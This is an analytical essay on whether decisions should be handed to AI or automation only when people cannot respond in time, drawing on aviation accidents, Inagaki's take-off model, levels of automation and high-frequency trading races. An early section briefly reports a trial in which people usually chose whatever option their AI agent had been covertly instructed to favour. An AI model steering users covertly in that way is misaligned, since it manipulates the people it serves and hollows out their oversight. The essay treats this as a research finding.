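# When decisions are too fast for people: where handing them to AI is justified and where it is not

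## The argument that AI should decide only what people cannot decide in time

A car's airbag inflates before the driver has understood that there was a collision, and anti-lock brakes adjust faster than any foot could. Few people object to machines acting on their own in these cases, and the obvious defence is that nobody could do the job by hand in time. Artificial intelligence (AI) now makes or shapes choices in trading, driving, medicine and war, and the same defence can be extended there into a general rule that people should hand over only the decisions they cannot make in time.

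Under the speed criterion, AI may decide only where a person could not respond in time, and people decide everything else. Part of its appeal is that it seems possible to apply just by measuring time. It also makes human control the default, so every handover to AI has to be justified. No single author seems to have set out the whole rule, but parts of it appear in engineering psychology, the debate on autonomous weapons and recent writing on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

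Because of the word "only", the rule contains two claims. The permissive claim is that delegation is justified when people are too slow. The restrictive claim is that people should keep the decisions they have time to make. Neither follows from the other. Someone who is glad of airbags but also wants software to sort the office mail, which isn't urgent, accepts the permissive claim and rejects the restrictive one. Someone else may want people to decide whatever they have time for, and still refuse to let a machine launch a nuclear weapon however short the warning.

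### Deciding, recommending and delegating

A decision here means the choice of an action. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a handbook chapter on how people and machines share control, distinguishes this from diagnosis, which is working out what is going on and which a machine can do without choosing an action. A machine that chooses an action but doesn't carry it out has made a recommendation. Delegation begins when a machine's choice takes effect without a person approving that particular choice.

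Two aircraft systems that Inagaki describes show the difference between recommendation and delegation. An airliner's traffic alert and collision avoidance system makes recommendations. When it predicts a mid-air collision, it tells the pilots what to do ("climb, climb, climb"). They should start the manoeuvre within five seconds, but they may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong, and the system cannot move the controls. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on some combat aircraft is an example of delegation. It first warns the pilot to pull up, but if the pilot does not respond, the computer takes over and flies the aircraft away from the ground without the pilot's approval.

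In practice, the line between a person deciding and an AI deciding is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a proposal for what AI developers should disclose about the decisions they pass to their own systems, cites a trial in which people, 86% of the time, chose the option their AI agent had been covertly instructed to favour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an older experiment by Green and Chen, in which participants judged pretrial case files with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, because they anchored on it. In both studies, people formally made decisions that a machine had done much to determine. Anyone who defends the restrictive claim therefore has to mean more by "staying with people" than that a person gives final approval.

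The usual terms for a person's role in an automated decision are in, on and out of the loop. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines them for weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input. Human Rights Watch sensibly counts a weapon with a human nominally on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to matter. That would presumably include a weapon that acts before its operator has time to override it.

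The phrase "human in the loop" has since spread well beyond weapons. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three fields. In aviation, the human in the loop was a user who had to prevent accidental harm. In the weapons debate, it was someone who authorised consequential acts, and in machine learning, it was someone who gave feedback for further training. A user of an AI agent may now have all three roles at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a more distant role, "over the loop", in which people set objectives and review results in bulk.

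Practitioners do not seem to use speed to decide whether people should be in the loop or on it. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone said that having a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a shift to humans on the loop. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at first and would remove them step by step as confidence in the system grew. Because that rule depends on trust, it would let AI take over slow decisions as readily as fast ones, which the restrictive claim forbids.

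### The argument in four premises

The case for the speed criterion can be put as follows.

1. Control premise: people should keep control of a decision wherever they can exercise it.
2. Lateness premise: some human answers come too late to help.
3. Timeliness premise: in those cases, a timely answer from a machine is better than a late one from a person.
4. Preference premise: where there is time, a human decision is preferable.

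The permissive claim follows from the lateness and timeliness premises together. The control premise does not conflict with it, because that premise covers only control that people can exercise. The restrictive claim follows from the control and preference premises.

Engineers know the control premise as the principle of human-centred automation, which holds that the human operator must remain the final authority. Inagaki calls the principle reasonable but doubts that it always holds. He quotes William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive aids for pilots, who pointed out in 1988 that people need an aid most when they have the least attention to spare for managing it. A pilot with enough spare capacity to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the task without it. So "can exercise" has to describe what a real person could do under load, which a formal right to intervene does not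 establish. Having enough time is not sufficient either, because an employee with a week to think but no power to stop anything has no control. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), an essay on control over advanced AI, lists time to intervene while it can still change the outcome as one condition of control, alongside authority inside the organisation and independent oversight from outside it.

The lateness premise is true of a case when a person's response time exceeds the time window. Response time is how long the person needs to notice, understand, choose and act. The window runs from the first sign that action is needed to the last moment at which action still helps. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002), writing on aviation psychology, define the window in nearly the same way when they describe Inagaki's model, in which automation takes over a task when a person cannot respond effectively within the window.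 The premise is certainly true of some cases. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, puts airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and defensive weapons in a region of "rapid action" where people have no time to intervene.

A short window can still be long enough for a person to act, as the five seconds of the collision-avoidance system show. Earlier detection also widens the window, and training or a clearer display cuts the response time. Anyone defending the premise has to show that the person would still be late after these measures had been tried.

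The timeliness premise compares a fast machine with a slow person and leaves out the possibility that nobody acts. If a late human answer is worthless, the machine's answer has to be better than doing nothing, and a fast mistake may not be. The premise is safest where designers can specify the right action in advance. Inagaki's example is the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The pilots began to climb as soon as the ground-proximity alarm sounded, but they forgot to retract the speed brake they had extended earlier. A mechanism that automatically retracted the brake at maximum thrust could have prevented the crash, and it is hard to think of a situation in which a pilot would want the speed brake and maximum thrust at once.

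By contrast, Shneiderman treats the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX as a case of excessive automation. The software depended on a single sensor, so its speed was no help when that sensor was wrong. Its designers believed the software could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it. Shneiderman accepts full automation for rapid action but asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring in use. Those safeguards, rather than the short deadline, would make the timeliness premise true in a given case.

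The remaining premise, the preference premise, has to provide most of the support for the restrictive claim. The simplest ground for it is that people decide better when they have time. Shneiderman observes that in medicine, law and portfolio management, an alert decision maker may be able to reflect on an algorithm's advice, consult colleagues or probe further. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), which favours systems that combine people and AI agents, responds similarly to the complaint that the human becomes a bottleneck. It treats response time as one term in a calculation of overall value, so a slight delay is acceptable if human input raises the success rate enough.

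This support is too weak for the claim that AI should decide only what people cannot decide in time. The same paper predicts that the best amount of human involvement will fall as AI improves. By its method, the premise no longer holds for a task once human input stops improving the result enough to justify the delay. Anyone who still wants people to make such decisions needs a reason other than the quality of the result, such as responsibility or a right to a human judge.

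*Human-controllable AI* (2025) sorts decisions by risk instead of speed. In high-risk operations, such as those involving surgical robots and autonomous weapons, AI may only support people, who make the final decision. The two rules give different answers for an implanted defibrillator. Because a mistake could kill, a rule based on risk alone would require a person to approve each shock, while the speed criterion would let the device act on its own.

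### Three meanings of "too fast"

So far, "too slow" has meant that a person would miss a deadline. People also call a process too fast for them in two other situations, and the speed criterion gives different results depending on which of these we count.

An airbag is a clear example of a decision that people are too slow to make. The single decision to inflate must be made in a fraction of a second, and adding more people would not help because none of them could react in time.

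Spam filtering is a problem of throughput, the number of decisions someone can make in a given period. Anyone can judge a single message in a moment, and most messages could wait an hour, but nobody can judge all the messages that reach a large mail provider. If a system produces 300 actions an hour and a careful check takes two minutes, checking everything takes 600 minutes of work each hour, or ten people working without a break. With nine, the backlog keeps growing. AI agents have made this an ordinary office problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who face intermediate steps and outputs that arrive faster than they can meaningfully review them.

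People need smoke alarms because no one can stay alert for smoke every night for ten years, even though someone who is awake and paying attention can smell it and shout soon enough. As machines take over more of a task, people are less continuously involved, and *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, explains that this makes attention harder to sustain. The user may go on approving actions while paying only superficial attention to the details. Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when an agent keeps asking for permission and its user stops looking closely at the requests.

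The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hiring more staff or checking only a sample can solve a throughput problem, and shorter shifts help with vigilance, but none of these helps when a decision must be made in a fraction of a second. Read strictly, the speed criterion covers only response time, and it would be a stretch to say that people "could not respond in time" when their employer has merely declined to hire enough of them. A looser reading that includes throughput and vigilance would permit delegating almost any decision that comes in bulk, including decisions on loan applications or benefit claims, where each person affected could easily wait a day for an answer.

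According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, all three forms of human oversight have limits. People in the loop, who approve each decision, start rubber-stamping when there are too many. People on the loop, who supervise the system, become less vigilant over time. People over the loop, who review its decisions, notice harm to individuals late. The paper suggests combining the three according to the stakes, with a person approving individual decisions above a certain value or where the person affected is vulnerable.

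### From the Fitts list to the levels of automation

The idea of dividing work by comparing people with machines goes back to a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Its eleven statements comparing the two are now known as the Fitts list. According to the report, people surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once.

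The list contains early versions of both halves of the speed criterion, with quick response among the machine's strengths and judgement among people's. It also covers the three meanings of "too fast", if one matches throughput with doing many things at once and vigilance with repetitive routine. But speed is only one of the machine's advantages on the list. Taken literally, the list also assigns dull, unhurried tasks to the machine, so it supports the permissive claim but not the restrictive one.

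Inagaki cites complaints that the list is overgeneralised and gives no quantities, and notes that a person's superiority at a task may vanish with fatigue or time pressure. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, collect more fundamental objections. In 1963, Jordan accepted the facts on the list but thought it was a mistake to compare people and machines, because they complement each other. Dekker and Woods rejected the assumption that either has fixed strengths and weaknesses, because automating part of a job changes what the person doing the rest is good and bad at. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap in trying to make a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

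De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend it as a simple approximation that captures the main pattern in automation, which is that people automate what machines do better. They also show that the 1951 authors were more careful than their reputation suggests. Those authors said they could not foresee what machines might later do, and urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when one broke down.

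The hedge about future machines was justified. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could already cite machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning by computer. The AI agents of 2026 work flexibly across tasks without step-by-step instructions, which weakens the list's claim that people are better at improvising. As the human column of the list gets shorter, it gives less support to the preference premise.

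In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. They proposed a scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone. A simplified version follows.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
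| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts unless it receives a veto within a limited time | May veto before time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own program so determines | May never learn of it |
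| 10 | Decides everything and acts alone | Nothing |

The most important division for delegation is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, as Inagaki notes, the person remains the final authority; from level 6 that is no longer assured. At level 5 the system needs the person's approval to act, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. If the time for a veto is shorter than the person's response time, level 6 is in practice the same as level 7. The ground collision system on combat aircraft is at level 6, and the airliner's collision-avoidance advice is at level 4.

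A simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki suggests that the right level of automation depends on whether the designer is more worried about missing the deadline or overloading the crew, and not just on how fast the process is. They modelled part of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear reactor and compared levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator.

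A single level of automation for a whole system is also too coarse. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. These stages correspond to the components of response time (noticing, understanding, choosing and acting). If a machine speeds up noticing and understanding, a person may still have enough time to choose. Automating the early stages can therefore sometimes solve the problem of people being too slow while leaving the decision to them.

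Even letting a machine filter information is a form of delegation, because the machine chooses what the person sees. Inagaki explains that during take-off, some aircraft delay the engine-fire bell until the plane has reached a certain height or some seconds have passed, so that it does not startle the crew at a critical moment. The delay is probably wise, but somebody decided long before the flight that the crew should not hear the bell immediately.

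A committee of the US National Research Council applied this scheme to air traffic control. It recommended high automation for acquiring and analysing information and, apart from certain decision aids, left decisions to human controllers. For selecting decisions, it recommended a high level of automation in low-risk functions and a low level in high-risk ones. The closest forerunner of the speed criterion in this literature therefore based the level of automation on risk, not on the time available to decide.

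Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators handle complex plants, agree with a fellow researcher that models like this scale may not describe what operators do in real systems, and that the gap between prediction and observation is frustrating. Shneiderman objects to using a single line, on which more automation always means less human control. He would plot the two separately, so that a surgical robot can be highly automated and still give the surgeon finer control of the incision. His chart has a corner for airbags and defibrillators, so it still allows machines to decide what people cannot decide in time. The claim that they should decide only those things is harder to defend, because it assigns each decision to either the person or the machine, and Shneiderman thinks a good design for a complex task often gives a large part to both.

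## When a person is too slow to decide

The permissive claim applies only where people are too slow, so to test it we have to find out how long they take. In a well-studied example from aviation, an engine fails during the take-off run, and the pilots have to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it warrants stopping, and pull back the throttles. According to Inagaki, they have one or two seconds to do all of this. The four tasks match the four parts of response time, and a delay in any one can use up all the available time.

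### From signal to response

Simple reaction time is the minimum time a person needs to respond to a signal. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports that when Francis Galton measured it in the nineteenth century, young people responded to visual signals in under 190 milliseconds. Recent large studies have found longer times, partly because test computers add delays. The healthy comparison group in *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances* had a median of 250 milliseconds for a visual signal and 209 for a sound.

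Much of that time passes before any movement begins. *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action* recorded brain activity while people pressed a key in response to an arrow on a screen. The visual areas of the brain responded about 110 milliseconds after the arrow appeared, and the keypress came at about 265 milliseconds, which would be much too late to start inflating an airbag.

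Choosing between responses takes longer. In 1885 the German researcher Merkel had people rest their ten fingers on ten keys. The Arabic numerals 1 to 5 stood for the fingers of the right hand and the Roman numerals I to V for those of the left, and each person lifted the finger that matched the numeral shown. As *Information Theory and Cognition* recounts, the psychologist William Hick later found, in Merkel's data and his own, that response time grows with the logarithm of the number of options. The usual modern form of Hick's law is

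T = T₀ + a log₂ N

where T is the average response time, N is the number of equally likely options, T₀ covers the time for seeing and moving, and a is the extra time for each doubling of the options. Hick's own version was a log(N + 1), with the extra 1 for the possibility that no signal comes. Suppose, for illustration, that T₀ is 0.2 seconds and a is 0.15. A choice between two options then takes 0.35 seconds, between four 0.5, and between eight 0.65.

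Practice can remove the delay that extra options cause. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, well-trained people respond equally fast however many options they have. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* reports that the delay also seems to vanish when the link between signal and response is very simple or over-learned. A person who is too slow at a decision as a beginner may therefore become fast enough with practice.

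Drills have a limit, though. Inagaki (1998), in the Japanese article *「人間中心の自動化」は何を目指す？* ("What is 'human-centred automation' aiming for?"), gives the example of the ground-proximity alarm. When pilots hear "pull up", they must climb at maximum thrust by reflex. During the rest of the flight, they must keep thinking and understand the situation before they act. Inagaki considers it unreasonable to expect people to switch cleanly between the two, because the habit they use constantly will tend to override the one they rarely need.

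### Alerts, surprise and inattention

Response times vary widely even in a laboratory, where people know that a signal is coming. *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue* cites average simple reaction times of 200 to 600 milliseconds, with a long tail of slow responses that may result from distraction, fatigue or lost attention. That tail matters more to a designer than the average, because a person who is usually quick enough may still miss a critical deadline.

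Sherry (2025) proposes a way to measure how often operators are too late when they have to intervene in an automated system. Observers time repeated trials of a procedure and calculate the share in which the operator finishes after the window has closed. The time the operator takes and the time available both vary with the circumstances, even when the same operator repeats the same procedure. Sherry sets the acceptable share of late finishes below 0.1%. The measured share is a usable estimate of P(late), the probability that a person will be too late, and is more informative than labelling a task "too fast for people".

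Cockpit alerts usually leave far more time than a simple reaction needs. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) reports that an airliner's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issues its advice 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, which is enough time for the five seconds pilots have to respond. The paper also reports that the enhanced ground-proximity system gives a caution 40 to 60 seconds before a possible impact and a warning at 20 to 30 seconds.

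Crews have nevertheless flown sound aircraft into the ground. In his 1998 article, Inagaki reports about four such crashes a year over the previous decade, which caused more than half of all deaths in air accidents. In 38% of the crashes the ground-proximity system gave no alarm, and in 30% the aircraft did not have one. In the remaining 32%, either the alarm came late or the pilots responded badly, for example by taking too long to decide or by ignoring it. Because that last figure combines late alarms with poor responses, it can't be used to estimate P(late). Some alarms were certainly late because of the equipment, since the older system sensed only the ground below and could miss a cliff ahead. The enhanced version added a terrain database to detect terrain ahead, which gave pilots more time and left the decision with them.

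People can also make bad decisions when they have enough time. In July 2002 two airliners collided over southern Germany although both carried TCAS. The two units had coordinated their advice, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb descended instead, because an air traffic controller had told them to, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. The pilots had time to carry out either instruction but followed the wrong one. The case for letting a machine fly this manoeuvre therefore rests on the danger of one crew departing from a coordinated plan, rather than on speed.

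Surprise mainly lengthens the time people need to understand what is happening. An Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse in 1994 during a test of how the autopilot coped with an engine failure. Inagaki (1997), in the Japanese article *ヒューマンマシンシステム* ("Human–machine systems"), reconstructs the timing. The crew switched on the autopilot six seconds after take-off. Two seconds later it changed by itself to a mode for levelling off. The captain did not notice the change and cut one engine as planned. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold a rate of climb it had calculated for two engines. Sixteen seconds after take-off, with the nose almost 30 degrees up, the captain asked what was happening. This was eight seconds after the change of mode, about thirty times a simple reaction time, even though the crew had planned the engine failure. He then took manual control, but too late to save the aircraft.

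Inattentive people are slower to notice a problem, and automation can make this worse by hiding it. Inagaki describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet near San Francisco in 1985. The autopilot compensated by lowering the opposite wing, which hid the aircraft's condition from the pilots while they concentrated on their falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet.

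In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, the engineer Amy Pritchett faults the design of most automation because it cannot detect when it is reaching its limits and alert the supervisor. The supervisor therefore has to watch for trouble and then step in fast, often with incomplete information and fading manual skills. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that an audience member at a 2012 event complained that airlines expect crews to handle any malfunction by hand but require them to leave the automation on from take-off until a few minutes before landing. Earlier delegation therefore causes some of the slowness that seems to justify further delegation.

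### Inagaki's take-off model

The rejected take-off is a harder test of the permissive claim than the airbag, because neither the person nor the machine can be sure what has happened. Under the standard rule, the pilot stops if an engine fails before the aircraft reaches a speed called V1, which the crew knows before take-off. If the engine fails at or above V1, the pilot takes off on the remaining power and makes an emergency landing. Near V1 the aircraft covers about 250 feet of runway every second, so a pilot who hesitates and then brakes may run off the end.

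The rule is simple but hard to apply, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure and may call for a different response. Stopping is also dangerous. Inagaki cites a common estimate that continuing the take-off would have prevented 80% of the accidents that followed a decision to stop.

His model makes four assumptions:

1. A sensor alerts the pilot to an engine failure, but the alert may be false.
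2. The pilot may judge the alert to be true or false, rightly or wrongly, or may hesitate between the two.
3. A hesitating pilot follows one of two policies. A trustful pilot assumes that the engine has failed, and a distrustful pilot assumes that it is working.
4. Wrong or late decisions have costs that depend on the situation. Continuing by mistake leads to an emergency landing after dumping fuel, stopping by mistake wastes a good take-off, and stopping too late leads to an overrun.

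Inagaki then calculates the expected loss after an alert sounds by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. He does this for an automated system, a trustful pilot and a distrustful pilot, at four points in the take-off run.

| When the alert comes | Who can start to stop before V1 | Whose expected loss is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot and computer | The pilot's, under either policy |
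| Below V1 but near it | Computer, and a pilot who does not hesitate | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | Computer only | Depends on the situation |
| Too close to V1 for anyone to stop in time | Neither | The computer's |

(The losses can also be equal in the first and last rows.) Inagaki concludes from this that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. Authority has to pass between them during the same take-off run, depending on the aircraft's speed when the alert comes.

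The top row of the table fits the speed criterion well. The pilot has time to decide and should do so, even at the risk of being slow or mistaken. A likely reason is that a person can sometimes recognise a false alert that an automatic system would act on.

In the bottom row, the aircraft should take off whether or not the engine has failed, so the computer needs only its speed reading and doesn't have to work out whether the alert is true. A pilot who sees the words "engine failure" has to translate them into an action, "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. Inagaki shows that if the display showed "go" instead, the pilot's expected loss in this row would equal the computer's. The computer's advantage here comes from the pilot's difficulty in interpreting the alert, and a better display could remove that advantage without delegation, at least in the mathematics.

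The display helped less in practice when Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested it in a flight simulator of a two-engine aircraft. People made the right decision more often when the screen showed "go" or "abort", but some overruns still happened when the human pilot had full authority. None happened when the computer could take over and continue the take-off once it determined that the pilot could no longer stop in time.

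The third row fits poorly with the permissive claim. Only the computer can begin to stop before V1, yet it does not always do better than the pilot in the model, probably because the alert may be false. A computer that brakes hard at high speed because of a faulty sensor abandons a good take-off. A pilot who is too slow to stop, or who distrusts the alert and carries on, does no harm in that case.

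Parasuraman and Byrne's summary of the model, in which automation takes over whenever a person cannot respond in the time available, is therefore simpler than the result. Inagaki's comparison also depends on how reliable the sensor is, how often pilots hesitate and how serious each mistake is.

### A simplified rule

A much simpler rule, which is an illustration and not part of Inagaki's model, shows how lateness and accuracy combine. It counts a late answer as a failure. A person who answers in time may still be wrong, with a probability equal to the human error rate. Delegate if

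machine error rate < P(late) + (1 − P(late)) × human error rate

The right-hand side is the rate at which the person fails, either by being late or by being wrong.

Suppose that a person decides too late with probability P(late) = 0.4, and errs 5% of the time when they decide in time. Their failure rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43, so a machine that errs 10% of the time is much better. If a clearer display or a longer warning cuts P(late) to 0.02, the person's failure rate falls to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069, and the machine is worse. The machine is better only when P(late) is above about 0.053, which is one missed deadline in nineteen.

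A machine that errs 3% of the time does better than people in both cases, even the one in which people almost always decide in time. On accuracy alone, the machine should make both decisions, so the restrictive claim again needs a reason other than accuracy.

The rule also goes wrong because it treats all failures as equally bad, when a wrong action can be worse than a late one. If a person is certain to be late, P(late) and the human failure rate are both 1, so the rule would favour a machine that errs 99% of the time.

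### The cost of false alarms

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, separate these failures. Their main example is a car whose computer detects that the vehicle in front is braking hard and that the driver hasn't reacted. The computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. If its two checks fail independently of each other, the probability that a warning prevents the accident is

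P(danger detected) × P(driver's inaction detected) × P(driver acts on the warning)

A warning depends on all three factors, but automatic braking needs only the first two, so it prevents at least as many accidents. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.8, a warning works 75% of the time and automatic braking works 94% of the time.

A system that warns the driver and one that brakes automatically are equally likely to raise a false alarm, because both depend on the same sensors and the same judgement of the traffic. But a needless warning is annoying and may teach the driver to distrust the system, while needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision.

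False alarms can outnumber real ones when danger is rare. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is dangerous and the machine mistakes one safe situation in 1,000 for a dangerous one. Even if it catches every real danger, it will act needlessly about ten times for each time it is needed. However slow people are, automatic action is then better than no action only if the average harm prevented by a needed intervention is more than ten times the average harm caused by a needless one. That might be true of gentle braking but not of a violent swerve.

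One remedy is to let the computer gather more information before it judges. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a later warning leaves the person less time to react. A machine that acts by itself doesn't need to leave that time, so it can wait almost until the last moment. This is probably the best speed-based argument for delegation, because a fast machine can give the person every second in which a human response might still work.

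### Ground collision avoidance

Inagaki explains that the automatic ground collision avoidance system on fighter aircraft warns the pilot and does not intervene if the pilot responds with an aggressive recovery.

The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16 fighters in 2014. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept pulling them up. The designers therefore made it wait until the last moment when the plane can still recover. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up hard, and the pilot can override it.

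In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and flew on. By the early 2020s the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s and their pilots. Both organisations have an interest in the system's success, and a count of saves leaves out any needless interventions. Still, there is little doubt that the student would have crashed without it.

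This case meets the conditions that the simplified rule leaves out. A pilot who has blacked out cannot respond, doing nothing leads to a crash, and climbing away from the ground is nearly always safe. Because the system waits, it also avoids intervening in most situations where a conscious pilot would have acted.

The system may also be easier to accept because it does what the pilot has failed to do. Inagaki and Sheridan report driving-simulator experiments in which the computer made no mistakes. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking after they had failed to brake, but they did not fully accept a system that blocked a lane change they were trying to make, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. The researchers suggest that people may resist a machine that forbids what they want to do. One solution they discuss is to stiffen the steering wheel, so that a driver who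 is sure can still turn it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Shneiderman criticises as excessive automation, was flight-control software that also moved an aircraft without the pilots' approval. Boeing added it because the larger engines of the 737 MAX changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If a sensor on the fuselage indicated the nose was too high relative to the airflow, the software adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds at a time. Pilots could counter this with a switch on the control column, but the software could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

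Boeing's safety case for MCAS depended on pilots reacting quickly, although slowness in controlling the nose themselves was not why Boeing had introduced the software. The company assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the crew would recognise the problem and respond within four seconds, in line with federal guidance. A US House of Representatives committee that investigated the aircraft reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

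The crews of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 faced several problems at once. In each aircraft, a false reading from a single sensor set off a stall warning that shook the control column and caused conflicting speed and altitude readings. MCAS then began adjusting the tail to push the nose down. The Lion Air captain countered it more than twenty times before handing over to the first officer, who could not hold the aircraft. The Ethiopian crew had been told about MCAS after the first crash and cut the electric power to the tail adjustment, as the procedure required, but they were flying too fast to turn the manual wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

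The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the assumption about response time in 2019. It found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the unwanted nose-down movement without simulating the sensor fault behind it, so the pilots faced one clear problem without the other alarms. The accident crews first had to work out which of several problems mattered. Hick's law, which describes how decisions take longer as the number of known options grows, only partly fits this case because the Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed.

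The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit suggested cutting the power to the tail adjustment, and the crew did so and landed safely. Their flight shows that a crew could respond correctly, but not that an ordinary crew would do so reliably within four seconds.

If designers rely on people to correct a machine, the system's failure rate is the machine's error rate multiplied by the probability that people fail to correct it. A designer who assumes that probability is one in a hundred when it is one in two will underestimate the failure rate by a factor of fifty. The designer then has to account for people's response time twice, once for the original task and once for correcting the machine. A ground collision avoidance system acts after the pilot's chance to respond has passed, whereas MCAS could act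 first, on a false reading, and leave the pilots to correct it before a deadline the software had created.

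## High-frequency trading

High-frequency trading firms use computers to send and cancel orders on exchanges within thousandths or millionths of a second, which no person can do. Airbags and ground collision avoidance systems also act faster than people can, and are rightly left to decide for that reason. Trading differs from these cases because the deadline comes from other traders trying to act first, rather than from a physical danger such as the ground below a diving plane.

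In the early 2000s, people still handled most trades. By 2019, algorithms accounted for 92% of trading volume in US stocks, according to *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025).

### The order book and the race

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the price and quantity of every offer to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted. A trade takes place when a new order to buy meets the lowest selling price in the book, or when a new order to sell meets the highest buying price. If several offers have the same price, the oldest trades first.

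A market maker is a trader who keeps offers open both to buy and to sell, for example to buy at £9.99 and to sell at £10.01. The two-pence difference, called the spread, pays the market maker for being ready to trade whenever somebody else wants to. It also has to cover losses on stale quotes, which are offers the market maker has not had time to update after news.

Suppose the price of a share-index future, a contract whose value follows the index, suddenly rises in Chicago. Shares in related companies are now worth more, and fast firms around the world learn this at almost the same moment. A market maker that has offered some of these shares at £10.01 tries to cancel the offer, while other firms send orders to buy at that price. At the exchange, gateways check the messages, a sequencer puts them in a single line and a matching engine processes them one at a time. If a buy order is ahead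 of the cancellation, its sender gets the shares at the old price. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage because the profit comes from a difference in delay, or latency.

Such races are hard to study because ordinary market data leave out the losers. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses 2.2 billion messages to and from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. The messages covered 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races each per day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A simple human reaction takes 250 milliseconds, at least 25,000 times as long. In about 4% of races, the first loser's message had arrived slightly before the winner's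 but lost because the exchange's equipment takes a variable time to process each message.

The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. But races made up 22% of trading volume in the 100 largest companies, and six firms won 82% of them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage costs other investors about 0.5 basis points, which is 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. They calculate that ending it would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. They put the sums at stake across the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion), although this extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange. They sensibly conclude that households need not worry about it when saving for retirement, but that it matters to large investors.

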